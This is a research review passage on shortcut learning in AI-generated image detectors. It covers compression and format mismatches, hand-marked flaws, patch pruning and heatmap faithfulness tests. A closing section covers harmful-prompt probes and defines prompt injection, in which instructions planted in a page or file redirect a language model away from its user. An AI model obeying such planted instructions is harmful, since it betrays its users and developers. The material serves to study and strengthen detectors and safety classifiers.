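A detector trained only on photographs from the MSCOCO collection and their DDA copies beat earlier detectors by 12.4 percentage points on GenImage with compressed fakes, 9.8 on Synthbuster and 17.7 on EvalGEN, a new test set with images from recent generators. It beat them by 7.2 points on images collected from the web, and its results varied less between generators. These comparisons are less informative than B-Free's about the value of matched data because the competing detectors differ in design as well as in training images.

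DDA copies also make a hard test. On a set built from them, the older detector NPR correctly identified 55.4% of the photographs and 28.1% of the fakes on average, which is worse than random guessing.

When DDA replaces high-frequency coefficients to remove the unwanted surplus of detail, it also removes any genuine generation traces in that range, so the detector never learns to use them. Because every training fake is a photograph that has passed through an autoencoder, the detector could also wrongly flag real photographs that have been through one for a harmless reason.

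### What matching leaves behind

Chen and colleagues criticise B-Free and the method of Rajan and colleagues for not matching file formats, which leaves room for a JPEG shortcut. The BIAS-ID results suggest that B-Free didn't rely on this shortcut much. Its ATS for JPEG was the lowest of the six detectors, and compression moved its predictions for photographs slightly towards "fake". If photographs had been the compressed class in training, the shortcut would have moved them towards "real". Rotation and reductions in size still affected B-Free's output. DRCT, which also trains on reconstructed photographs, classified nearly all photographs as fake after WebP compression, so matching the content of training images doesn't by itself make a detector insensitive to processing.

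Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, argue that detectors keep learning new shortcuts after researchers have removed the known ones. One detector's training loss dropped to about 0.2 within roughly 100 steps, and they take this as a sign that it had learned something too easy. To counter this, they add learned noise to the network's internal features during training, which raised average accuracy by up to 8 points. The gain is useful, but the fast drop in loss is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a strong and legitimate generation trace would also be easy to learn.

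BIAS-ID can't settle such arguments, because it only measures changes that someone has thought to include. A detector might be insensitive to JPEG, WebP, resizing, rotation and greyscale and still depend on, say, a camera's sharpening filter. The test images could also contain hidden differences, so the researchers used two pairs of collections. The second pair, CLIC2020 and SynthCLIC, revealed failures even on unaltered images. DRCT averaged 0.79 for photographs and 0.80 for fakes, and its ROC-AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing. B-Free's average for fakes was 0.50 on SynthCLIC, compared with 0.93 on Synthbuster. Similarly, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm* reports that UnivFD, FatFormer and RINE could behave in opposite ways on the same generator's images, depending on whether the test used photographs from RAISE or COCO.

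Differences in subject or style could explain some of this, but a score shift can't measure them. The method needs two versions of one image that differ in a single property, and no simple operation turns a landscape into a portrait without changing anything else. A detector that had learned to associate close-up faces with fakes could therefore pass every test in BIAS-ID.

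## Whether detectors use the flaws that people can see

Existing detectors seem to make very little use of the flaws that people can see, such as malformed hands. The effect of these flaws is harder to isolate than that of compression or rotation, which don't change what a photograph shows. Repairing a malformed hand means repainting part of the picture, which may leave new traces. Most researchers have therefore marked visible flaws manually and checked whether detectors respond to them.

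### Comparing detectors with hand-marked flaws

Xiao and colleagues captioned 4,000 photographs and gave the captions to 13 image generators. Twelve annotators then outlined the visible flaws in about 3,000 of the fakes. Three annotators worked on each image in turn, adding flaws the previous ones had missed, and the researchers kept marks even when the annotators disagreed about them. Of the 18,202 flaws marked, about 79% were low-level distortions, 17% were badly built objects, and 4% violated common sense or physical law.

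A detector that relied on visible flaws should catch heavily flawed fakes more often than clean ones. In tests of seven published detectors, accuracy had no significant correlation with the share of the image that was flawed. The detectors also didn't do consistently better on fakes with visible flaws than on fakes without any.

The researchers also compared each detector's attribution maps with the annotators' outlines of flaws. They measured overlap as the area covered by both divided by the total area covered by either. If a flaw and a highlighted region each have 100 pixels and share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 11%.

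| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Fakes caught | Overlap with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 48.6% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| UnivFD | 50.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| FatFormer | 52.1% | 16.3% | 0.5% |
| DRCT, CLIP version | 53.0% | 71.4% | 0.7% |
| Gram-Net | 62.7% | 95.0% | 5.8% |
| CoDE | 76.5% | 57.2% | 2.9% |
| DRCT, ConvNeXt version | 82.5% | 74.8% | 9.0% |

Some of these overlaps mean little. UnivFD caught only 1% of the fakes, so it gave almost no "fake" verdicts for its maps to explain. CoDE and the ConvNeXt version of DRCT are more informative because they worked reasonably well and their overlap was still low. However, the table has no random-map baseline, and a heatmap is only indirect evidence of what a detector uses. The accuracy comparison supports the same conclusion without relying on heatmaps.

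*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* tests this more directly. The researchers inpainted part of a photograph, then restored the original pixels outside the edited region. This kept the generated content and any flaws in it, but removed the decoder's trace from the background. Accuracy on these images and the matching photographs fell from 94% to 55% for a detector by Corvi and colleagues, and from 98% to 58% for the DDA detector. The accuracy of two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, fell from over 90% to about 55%.

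B-Free kept 81% accuracy overall but only 56% on images where the edit covered at most a fifth of the picture. Half of the edits covered less than about 4%, and many may have contained no visible flaw, so the test mainly shows that detectors make little use of small generated regions. The accuracy of 153 human participants also fell on the restored images, from 63.8% to 56.2%. The decoder can visibly distort the background, and in one example, an edit to a nose also altered an eye.

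### Where people look

Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to click on one or two suspicious places in each of 52 fakes and explain their choices. When participants selected part of a person, 62.3% of their selections were faces or hands. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the clicks with maps from 16 attribution methods applied to four detectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when their highlighted areas don't overlap.

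When the clicks were split by reason, the average similarity for the best combination of method and detector ranged from 0.18 for unnatural backgrounds to 0.43 for famous people behaving oddly. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated maps would be. Reporting the best combination raises them, while splitting the clicks makes the human maps sparser and probably lowers them.

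Comparing generators is more useful, because detectors that relied on visible flaws should have agreed with people best on the images with the most noticeable flaws. Those images came from DALL-E 2, but similarity was lower for them.

### How much a detector can learn from one patch

Detectors can work without visible flaws because even small, plain pieces of an image contain enough evidence. In *Look Closer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided each picture of a face into 16 squares and trained detectors on one square per picture. Accuracy was 98.78% with random squares and 99.01% with whole pictures. The plainest squares gave 98.66% and the most complex ones 94.91%, although a plain square seems less likely to contain a visible flaw. The researchers chose some of the paper's models by their scores on test data, so the small differences mean little.

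In *All Patches Matter, More Patches Better*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) filled an image with copies of one randomly chosen patch, and detectors still reached 90% accuracy on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. The detectors could have relied partly on GenImage's compression mismatch, which is also present in every patch.

Given a whole image, however, detectors often depended on only a few patches. Yang and colleagues estimated each patch's effect from the network's raw outputs for the two labels, before their conversion to probabilities:

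δ = output for "generated" − output for "real"

effect of a patch = δ(whole image) − δ(image with that patch set to zero).

If δ is 3.0 for the whole image and 0.5 without the patch, the patch's effect is 2.5. In detectors with ordinary training, a few patches had large effects and most had small ones. Blanking a single patch lowered accuracy by 18.7% on average.

A detector can reach a verdict from one patch, so it is odd that losing one can impair detection so much. Yang and colleagues think that detectors learn the easiest evidence first and then stop learning other evidence. The blank square could also push scores towards "real" because it is unfamiliar. Blanking patches in real photographs as well would help to distinguish these explanations.

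The researchers trained the detector to use more of each image by showing it photographs in which a diffusion model had rebuilt randomly chosen patches. They also trained the network to represent all generated patches similarly. Average accuracy on GenImage rose from 91.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 97.2%. When large parts of the test images were masked, the share of fakes it caught fell by only about 5%, which supports their view that the ordinary detectors had missed usable evidence. But the patch effects don't show whether that evidence was a visible flaw or an invisible trace.

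### Training detectors to find flaws

Xiao and colleagues also tried to make detectors use visible flaws. They trained a network to give a verdict on the whole image and to map its flaws, and compared it with the same kind of network trained only to give verdicts. It found distorted letters and edges much better than errors that require knowledge of the world:

| Kind of flaw | Flawed pixels it found | Pixels it marked that were flawed |
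|---|---|---|
| Edges and shapes | 55.6% | 29.8% |
| Lettering and symbols | 52.3% | 43.3% |
| Object structure | 25.5% | 17.9% |
| Textures | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| Colour | 5.4% | 8.4% |
| Common sense | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| Physics | 0.8% | 3.4% |

Learning to find flaws hardly helped the network tell fakes from real photographs. It caught 92.0% of fakes, up from 85.8%, but its balanced accuracy slipped from 89.3% to 89.1%, so it must have correctly recognised fewer real photographs, about 86% instead of 93%.

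For the network that had learned about flaws, the flaw map overlapped the annotators' outlines by 27.3%, but the attribution map for its verdict overlapped them by only 4.8%, less than the 8.8% for the network that had never learned about flaws. Apparently the first network could find many flaws without basing its verdict on them.

The researchers then penalised a detector built on DINOv2 for attending to the wrong places. For each patch p, let A(p) be the network's attention to it when scoring the image as fake, and F(p) the share of its pixels inside a marked flaw. In photographs, F is zero everywhere. The penalty is the average over all patches of

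w(p) · (A(p) − F(p))²,

where w is 1 for patches with a flaw and λ, a number between 0 and 1, for the rest. For example, attention of 0.1 to a half-flawed patch costs (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16. With λ = 0.4, attention of 0.5 to an unflawed patch costs 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

The table shows balanced accuracy and F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, averaged over ten training runs:

| Test set | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | F1, no penalty | F1, penalty |
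|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-marked set | 85.7% | 87.1% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Synthbuster | 69.1% | 72.1% | 55.9% | 63.2% |
| Chameleon | 71.4% | 71.2% | 62.7% | 63.5% |
| Community Forensics | 69.7% | 69.8% | 58.2% | 61.4% |

The gains in accuracy were small, and F1 rose more because the detector caught more fakes. In a second experiment with a different training method, aligning the detector's attention with flaws improved accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 points on the four sets. Aligning attention with random or unflawed regions mostly made accuracy slightly worse, so the location of the flaws mattered.

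The penalty raised the overlap between the detector's maps and the flaws from 0.5% to 14.0%. This is weak evidence that the verdict now depends on flaws, because the training directly rewarded attention to them. A high λ, which strongly discourages attention elsewhere, could lower recall. Moderate values of 0.4 or 0.6 gave better F1 scores, so the detector probably still needed evidence outside the visible flaws.

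### High accuracy from recognising photographs

A detector can miss most fakes and still have respectable accuracy because it recognises nearly all photographs. *Dissect and Prune* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls this prediction asymmetry. Yang and colleagues list an extreme example from the Chameleon benchmark, where a detector called Fusing caught none of the fakes and still scored 57%, because about 57% of the images are photographs.

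The asymmetry often gets worse after ordinary processing. Kim and colleagues tested detectors on images from nine generators, before and after random compression, resizing and colour changes. They also repaired two of the detectors by removing some of their channels. These are the average shares that each detector classified correctly:

| Detector | Photographs, original | Fakes, original | Photographs, processed | Fakes, processed |
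|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 67.2% | 95.9% | 94.2% | 12.2% |
| SAFE | 97.8% | 92.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% |
| Corvi and colleagues | 99.9% | 86.5% | 97.3% | 47.7% |
| The same, pruned | 96.3% | 100.0% | 76.5% | 90.2% |
| Rajan and colleagues | 99.9% | 75.0% | 99.9% | 58.2% |
| The same, pruned | 97.4% | 99.2% | 95.1% | 89.5% |

Kim and colleagues blame two kinds of shortcut. Detectors associate certain processing traces with photographs, and they rely on fragile marks specific to the generators used in training. For instance, the detectors by Corvi and by Rajan were trained on some photographs with WebP compression but on no fakes with it. When fakes were saved as WebP, the share that Corvi's detector caught fell to 33.8% at quality 90 and 3.6% at quality 50, although the detector still recognised nearly all photographs.

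The researchers argue that a simple failure to generalise would have lowered accuracy on both real and fake images. But a detector that calls images real by default would lose accuracy only on the fakes. NPR is a better example of a processing bias, since processing also made it label many more photographs real. Even so, the reason might be that processing removed fine texture that NPR had mistaken for a sign of upsampling.

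### Pruning with partly generated images

To decide which channels to remove, Kim and colleagues made images that were partly real and partly generated. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to fill a random rectangle in each photograph, kept the original pixels outside it and blurred the boundary. Because they knew exactly which pixels were generated, they could label each of the 2,048 channels in the network's last convolutional layer by where it responded:

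S = average activation inside the rectangle − average activation outside it.

A channel that averages 0.9 inside and 0.2 outside has a score of +0.7, so it responds more to generated content. A channel with a negative score responds more to the real background. The researchers averaged the scores over about 6,400 images.

They then saved images as WebP files and measured how much each channel's activations changed. Channels at both extremes of S tended to change the most, so the researchers removed a share of channels from each end, trying values from 5% to 30%, and retrained only the network's final layer. This removed even the channels that respond most strongly to generated pixels, because those responses were also among the easiest to disturb.

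After pruning, Corvi's detector caught 90.2% of the processed fakes instead of 47.7%, but it wrongly flagged 23.5% of the processed photographs instead of 2.7%. This would be a problem wherever fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images were fake, the original detector would raise about 48 correct flags and 267 false ones, and the pruned one about 90 correct and 2,327 false. The share of correct flags would fall from 15% to 4%.

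For Rajan's detector, the same calculation gives a fall from about 85% to 16%, even though pruning seems to have worked much better on it. The pruned detectors did rank processed images better. ROC-AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.923 for Corvi's detector and from 0.929 to 0.971 for Rajan's, so a higher threshold could remove some of the false alarms.

Which channels are pruned doesn't seem to depend much on the inpainting model, since two other models led to mostly the same choices. It is less clear how much pruning itself contributed, because the researchers also added the partly generated images when they retrained the final layer. Training whole detectors from scratch with these images helped little, but a closer control would retrain only the final layer on the same images, either without pruning or after removing random channels.

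Pruning also doesn't make the verdicts easier to check. The method identifies which channels respond to generated pixels, but not what in those pixels they respond to. The channels it keeps are those that don't respond much more strongly to one region than the other.

### Verdicts that nobody can check by eye

Ignoring visible flaws may be a sound strategy for sorting large numbers of images, because current networks are poor at finding the subtler flaws and small plain patches can contain plenty of evidence.

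In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, the detector by Corvi and colleagues flagged as fake 91% of real photographs that had merely passed through an autoencoder. Someone disputing such a verdict could point out that the photograph has no malformed hands or impossible shadows, but this wouldn't prove the detector wrong, because good fakes may have no visible flaws either.

Models that explain their verdicts in words haven't solved this problem. Xiao and colleagues found that FakeVLM caught 98.9% of fakes but recognised only 43.7% of real photographs as real, and that its explanations were often vague. LEGION reported a flaw in every image, real or fake, probably because it was trained only on fakes. The general-purpose models in the study, which are now old, mostly did no better than chance at telling whether a given kind of flaw was present, except for distorted lettering.

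For now, it seems safer to treat a visible flaw as separate evidence that an image is fake than as an explanation of a detector's score. A person can check that the lettering on a sign is garbled without knowing what the detector relied on.

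## A marketplace photo detector whose repair moved the shortcut

Online marketplaces approve refunds partly based on buyers' photographs, so a convincing fake can be worth money. A moderator who rejects a photograph may have to justify the decision on appeal, and a score alone gives no reasons the buyer can dispute. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector for photographs in product reviews and tested whether heatmaps could serve as evidence for its verdicts. They first had to fix the detector's reliance on a compression shortcut, and their first repair replaced it with another shortcut.

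### A near-perfect score on mismatched files

The collection has 186,527 images, of which 169,751 are real photographs from public reviews on a marketplace and 16,776 are fakes from ten generators. The researchers made each fake by giving a generator a real review photograph as a reference and a prompt that could ask for hands, glare or a product defect, so that the result would look like a buyer's snapshot. They held out a fifth of the products for testing, so no product appeared in both training and test images. About 9% of the test images were fake, so random scores would give a PR-AUC of about 0.09.

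The real photographs were WebP files because the service that hosted them had converted them, while the fakes were JPEGs. GenImage has the same kind of mismatch, in different formats.

The detector combines two descriptions of each image. Perception Encoder, a large pretrained image model whose weights stay fixed, produces one from a copy shrunk to 336 pixels. The other consists of what the researchers call forensic features, 44 hand-designed measurements of the frequency spectrum and fine texture at the original resolution. A small trained network turns both into a score.

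The detector reached a PR-AUC of 0.9999 on held-out products. When the researchers re-encoded the test fakes as WebP at quality 80, PR-AUC fell to 0.7254. At the threshold where 95% of flags were correct, recall fell from 100% to 34%. Testing on held-out products had not exposed the problem because the real and fake files differed in the same way in training and in testing.

Re-encoding only the fakes could also have destroyed genuine traces of generation. The researchers ran five public detectors on the same files, and PR-AUC changed by at most 0.07. This is weak reassurance, because the best of the five started at only 0.300, which left little room for a drop. A second version of their own detector, which used the image model DINOv3 in place of Perception Encoder, more convincingly suggests that plenty of usable evidence survived. Its PR-AUC fell by only 0.032, and it still caught 81.6%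 of the re-encoded fakes at 95% precision.

### Re-encoding only the fakes

As a fix, Kuturin and colleagues converted the training fakes to WebP too, retrained the detector and tested it on fakes converted in the same way. The detector reached a PR-AUC of 0.9976, so the fix appeared to work.

They then tried a few dozen files by hand, including fakes exactly as the generators had returned them. The results make sense only when set beside each file's history:

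| Files | Encoding history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | Marketplace's WebP | None of 15 flagged |
| Re-encoded fakes | Generator's JPEG, then the researchers' WebP | Probability of being fake above 0.99 |
| The same fakes, untouched | Generator's JPEG | 5 of 20 caught |
| Real photographs, re-encoded | Marketplace's WebP, then the researchers' WebP | All labelled fake |

The detector had learned to recognise the researchers' own conversion step. Both classes were now WebP files, but only the fakes had been converted, so the marks left by conversion predicted the label as reliably as the file format had before. The last row of the table is the strongest evidence, because converting a real photograph can't add any trace of generation. The detector that Ricker and colleagues trained with only the fakes compressed behaved the same way.

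The detector caught 24.7% of the untouched fakes in the full test set, and the median probability it gave them of being fake was 0.0004. The re-encoded test had hidden this failure because its fakes, like the training fakes, had gone through a conversion that the real photos had not.

### The same final encode for both classes

For the second repair, the researchers put every training image, real or fake, through the same final step, which limited its longer side to 1,200 pixels and saved it as WebP at quality 80. They also dropped the 44 forensic features, which respond most directly to compression. On untouched files, PR-AUC rose from 0.6732 to 0.8540 and the median probability for fakes from 0.0004 to 0.9999. The detector caught 68.6% of the fakes, while its false positive rate rose from 0.15% to 0.76%.

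Two things had changed at once, so Kuturin and colleagues trained detectors with all four combinations, three times each with different random seeds. These are the average PR-AUCs on untouched files:

| | Only fakes re-encoded | Same final encode for both |
|---|---|---|
| With forensic features | 0.680 | 0.892 |
| Without forensic features | 0.716 | 0.857 |

The shared encode raised PR-AUC by 0.212 with the forensic features and by 0.141 without them. The researchers report the average of these gains, +0.176 (standard error 0.009). Dropping the features raised PR-AUC by 0.036 when only the fakes had been re-encoded and lowered it by about as much under the shared encode, so the average effect was zero. The features were harmful only while they gave the detector a compression cue to learn, so the researchers put them back. Their final detector scored 0.892.

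The experiment also shows that the pretrained image model could pick up the compression cue without forensic features, although the researchers describe the model as nearly blind to compression traces. With only the fakes re-encoded, the detector without those features scored 0.998 on its own re-encoded test and 0.716 on untouched files. Changing only the encoding of the training images raised the score on untouched files to 0.857.

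However, "encoding" here includes resizing. Unlike the one-sided step, the shared step limited the size of every image. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing a size cue like the one in GenImage, and comparing the four combinations can't separate that from the effect of compression.

Saving the real and fake images as JPEGs in the same way would have been a useful further check. The researchers wrote the code but never ran it, because they saw that it could create another shortcut. The fakes start as JPEGs and might keep their original eight-pixel grid, while the marketplace's conversion to WebP would have disturbed any such grid in the real photographs. If so, saving both as JPEGs would add a new grid that lined up with an older one only in the fakes. The researchers planned to prevent this by shifting each image by a random 0 to 7 pixels before saving it.

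### How much the encoding history still matters

The untouched test files still differ in format, so a good score on them doesn't prove that the final detector ignores compression. To check this, the researchers took 1,500 real and 1,500 fake images and scored each one under eight encoding histories, including JPEG at two qualities, one or two rounds of WebP, and resizing. They recorded the gap between each image's highest and lowest probability, and whether its verdict changed:

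| | First-repair detector | Final detector |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap in probability | 0.9988 | 0.0001 |
| Mean gap in probability | 0.648 | 0.328 |
| All images whose verdict changed | 59.0% | 33.0% |
| Fakes whose verdict changed | 97.5% | 59.1% |

Changing a file's history typically moved the first-repair detector's probability across almost its whole range. The final detector is much steadier on the median image, but a third of all images still crossed the decision threshold under some history. Since the sample was half real and half fake, the figures imply that about 7% of real photographs and 59% of fakes crossed it. Someone could often get a fake past the detector by saving it in another format.

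When each file got one of the histories at random, regardless of its label, the final detector's PR-AUC was 0.9769, practically the same as the 0.9752 it scored on the untouched files in this balanced sample. The first-repair detector's PR-AUC fell from 0.9116 to 0.8459. So the final detector can rank the classes well without a difference in format between them, but a fixed threshold remains unreliable when the files' histories vary.

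Traces of a file's earlier history also survive a shared final encode. The researchers trained a classifier on the forensic features alone, using a dataset in which 25.4% of the images were fake. Its PR-AUC was 0.9252 when only the fakes had been re-encoded, 0.7145 after the shared encode, and 0.5927 when each file's final format was random. They treat the signal that survives the shared encode as a leftover compression cue. Some of it could equally come from image generation, since the features measure spectra and fine texture, which generators also alter.

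They add that the final detector barely uses this information, because including the features raised validation PR-AUC by only 0.0009. That conclusion may be too optimistic, because the same features added about 0.036 on untouched files in the experiment with four combinations.

The collection may contain shortcuts other than compression. About 27% of the fakes show products from nine categories of sports nutrition, so a detector could learn that a tub of protein powder suggests a fake. The researchers mention this risk but did not measure accuracy by category. All the real photographs also come from one marketplace. In one run with the final settings, PR-AUC on untouched files varied by generator, from 0.954 for images from Riverflow to 0.366 for those from Microsoft's MAI-Image.

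### Testing a heatmap by blurring what it highlights

A heatmap shown to a moderator implies that the highlighted region caused the verdict. Kuturin and colleagues therefore required each map to pass a causal test. Blurring the regions it highlights had to lower the detector's score more than blurring regions chosen by a map made without using the detector. They needed this comparison because blurring almost any part of an image changes the score somewhat.

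They measured the effect with AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. The procedure blurs an image in stages, starting with the regions the map ranks highest, and averages the fall in score over the stages:

AOPC = (1/K) Σ [s(x) − s(xₖ)], summed over k = 1, …, K.

Here s is the detector's score before it is converted to a probability, x is the original image, and xₖ is the image after stage k. To make scores comparable across images, the researchers scaled each image's scores using the scores of the original and a completely blurred copy.

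Suppose the scaled score starts at 1 and falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0 over three stages. The drops from the starting score are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so AOPC, their average, is 0.8. If a random map gives scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, its AOPC is about 0.67, and the first map's advantage is about 0.13. A map passed only if the 95% interval for its average advantage over the random map was entirely above zero.

The researchers compared 17 maps with the random one on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one area, and on 60 fully generated images. Two of the 17, a blob in the centre of the image and a map of its edges, were further controls that ignored the detector. The other 15 came from attribution methods of several kinds:

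- Occlusion blurs one small patch at a time and records how far the score falls.
- RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives most weight to the parts that were visible when the score was high.
- Attention rollout combines the attention weights of a transformer's layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the output.
- Grad-CAM weights the grids in a late layer by how strongly the score responds to them. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are variants of it.

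For the final detector, 12 of the 17 maps passed on edited images and 8 on generated ones. The table gives the average advantage over the random map for some of them, with the 95% interval in brackets:

| Map | Edited images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | +0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
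| LayerCAM | +0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | +0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) |
| Centre blob | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
| Edge map | +0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |

On edited images, only the two controls and the three Grad-CAM variants failed. Grad-CAM is one of the most common methods in papers on fake-image detectors, yet on generated images it did worse than a random map. The 34 comparisons were not corrected for multiple testing, so about one map might pass by chance, but chance can't explain 20 passes.

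Perturbation methods may have had an unfair advantage, because occlusion builds its map by blurring patches and the test also blurs patches to check the map. But attention rollout doesn't perturb the image and still came third on both sets of images, so the shared use of blur probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### Why every map failed on the first-repair detector

The researchers had earlier tested almost the same set of maps on the first-repair detector, using 100 edited images, 96 of which the detector classified as real. No map showed an advantage over the random one, and even occlusion scored −0.18 (interval −0.57 to +0.23). On generated images, two maps narrowly passed, about what chance would produce.

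The detector gave nearly every edited image a firmly negative score, and blurring parts of the image barely changed it, so there was little variation for any map to explain. The scaling probably magnified noise, because it divided by the small difference between the original and the blurred copy. The interval for occlusion was about ten times as wide as on the final detector, far wider than the smaller number of images would explain.

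RISE's maps contained no positive evidence for "fake" on 96 of the 100 images, the same 96 that the detector had called real. The attribution methods hadn't changed between the two runs, so their failure here was mostly due to the detector. Someone who had seen only this run might have concluded that attribution methods don't work on fake-image detectors, as the random-looking pixel maps for GAN detectors had suggested.

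Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found a similar dependence for Grad-CAM. Biswas divided each face image into 64 patches, removed one patch at a time and checked whether the patches Grad-CAM ranked highest were those whose removal changed the detector's score most. Agreement was good for generators whose fakes the detector detected well, and close to zero for generators whose fakes it could not detect. Across 20 generators, this agreement correlated with the detector's ROC-AUC at 0.94.

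This is a reason not to dismiss Grad-CAM for every detector. The detectors in Biswas's test were convolutional networks trained on face swaps, where the evidence may be concentrated in parts of the face. The marketplace detector uses a transformer, for which Grad-CAM needs adapting, and the evidence it relies on may be spread across the whole picture.

Biswas also encountered saturation at the other end of the scale, where a good detector gives obvious fakes a probability very close to 1. Removing one region hardly lowers that probability, so an ordinary deletion test ranked the maps as worst for the generators the detector caught best. Comparing only the order of the patches avoids this problem.

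### What passing the test establishes

Passing the test shows only that blurring a map's highlighted regions affects the detector's output more than blurring random ones. Kuturin and colleagues call this a necessary condition and say they have not demonstrated a faithful explanation. A failed test is also inconclusive, because a larger sample might have revealed a small advantage over random regions.

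The choice of blur also matters. The researchers repeated the test on the first-repair detector with the average colour in place of blur. The advantage of one of their own methods, which scores whole objects or regions instead of square patches, went from −0.755 to +2.359, and two related methods also changed from negative to positive. All of these intervals included zero. A handful of images produced most of the positive average, and the method beat the random map on only 53 of 120 images. The reversal is better evidence that the measurement was unstable than that one fill is right. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on the final detector, so all of its results depend on blur.

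In a clearer example from outside forensics, the choice of fill for removed pixels changed which heatmaps scored best. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps for networks that sort defects on semiconductor wafers. They averaged the predicted class's probability as they removed the highlighted pixels, so lower scores are better. With zeros as the fill, attention rollout on a small vision transformer scored best (0.221) and Grad-CAM on a ResNet scored much worse (0.486). With blur, the ResNet's maps came first (0.559) and the transformer's came third of four (0.693). Blurring may leave a compact defect recognisable to the classifier, which penalises a map that has located it precisely. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, adds that the size of the removed regions and the choice of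 class score can also affect such tests.

The marketplace study also scored each map on its overlap with the area that the AI tool edited, and the results hardly matched those of the causal test. Average precision over pixels was 0.466 for the best map, 0.462 for the centre blob, 0.256 for occlusion and 0.170 for the random map. The blob did well because many edits were large and near the middle. Occlusion, which was near the top of the causal test, did far worse than the blob, which ignores the detector. Another method passed the causal test on both sets of images but had a lower overlap score than the random map.

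Xiao and colleagues reported their overlap figures without such controls, so those figures warrant the same caution. The outlines of the edits in the marketplace study were also imprecise. For the tool that made half of the edits, typically about a third of the changed area lay outside the target region.

The sample also has only 60 generated images, and some of the edited photographs share a background, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. The researchers had built the detector for fully generated images, and it unsurprisingly flagged only 75 of the 200 edited ones. They ran no study with moderators, so we do not know whether even a map that passes would help anyone make a better decision. They propose showing one of their maps beside the score as a pointer to a region, not as an explanation.

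### Heatmaps published without such a test

Other recent papers rely on heatmaps without checking them against the detector. Poletti and colleagues compared heatmaps with people's clicks, and took it as "thoroughly established" by the methods' original papers that such maps reflect how a detector decides. The marketplace results count against that assumption, because the same method passed on one detector and failed on another. A heatmap could therefore closely match human clicks and still have little to do with the detector's verdict.

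Display choices can make a heatmap look more conclusive than it is. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) kept the top 10% of each heatmap, enlarged and smoothed those areas, and then discussed the results as evidence of flaws such as a bus with abnormal ground clearance. The heatmap doesn't show that the ground clearance affected the detector's score, even though a viewer can see that the bus looks wrong. A direct check would have been to blur the gap under the bus, separately blur an equally large area elsewhere, and compare how much the score changed.

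*Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) is more careful. It shows Grad-CAM images for two face detectors, one responding across the upper face and the other mainly near the eyes, and warns readers not to treat the highlighted areas as verified signs of manipulation.

In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on paintings and on imitations from older generators, then tested them on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The detectors missed 43–58% of the new fakes. To help explain why, the researchers used Grad-CAM to compare, for one detector, the most confidently caught older fake and the most badly missed new one in each of ten art styles. The maps were focused for the older fakes and faint or scattered for the new ones, which the researchers read as a sign that the newer generator doesn't leave the cues the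 detector had learned.

The paper presents the maps only as qualitative illustrations, and its reading of them is plausible. But the images were chosen by their detector scores, and Grad-CAM shows positive evidence for the chosen label. An image with a very low score for "AI-generated" has little of that evidence, so its map may be faint simply because its score is low.

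## Harmful-prompt and prompt-injection classifiers that react to wording

Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, which can differ in phrasing as consistently as GenImage's photographs and fakes differ in file format. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful prompts had learned such differences. The probes were almost perfect on the collections they were trained on, but missed most harmful prompts from other collections and flagged harmless sentences that resembled harmful ones. Similar faults affect classifiers for prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in a message, web page or file so that a language model obeys them instead of its user or developer.

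### Probes that failed on new collections

Wang and colleagues recorded a language model's final-layer activations at the last token of each prompt. They trained a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes, on the activations from one harmless and one harmful collection, using at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two collections always exceeded 98%.

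For a harder test, they trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, and one of two harmful collections. They tested these probes on three collections that played no part in training. The table gives the share of prompts flagged as harmful, as a range over seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters:

| Harmful training set | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
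|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

With ForbiddenQuestions, the results were often worse than guessing. For six of the seven models, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A probe that guessed would flag both about equally often, so these probes had probably learned a cue that was associated with harmless prompts in the new data.

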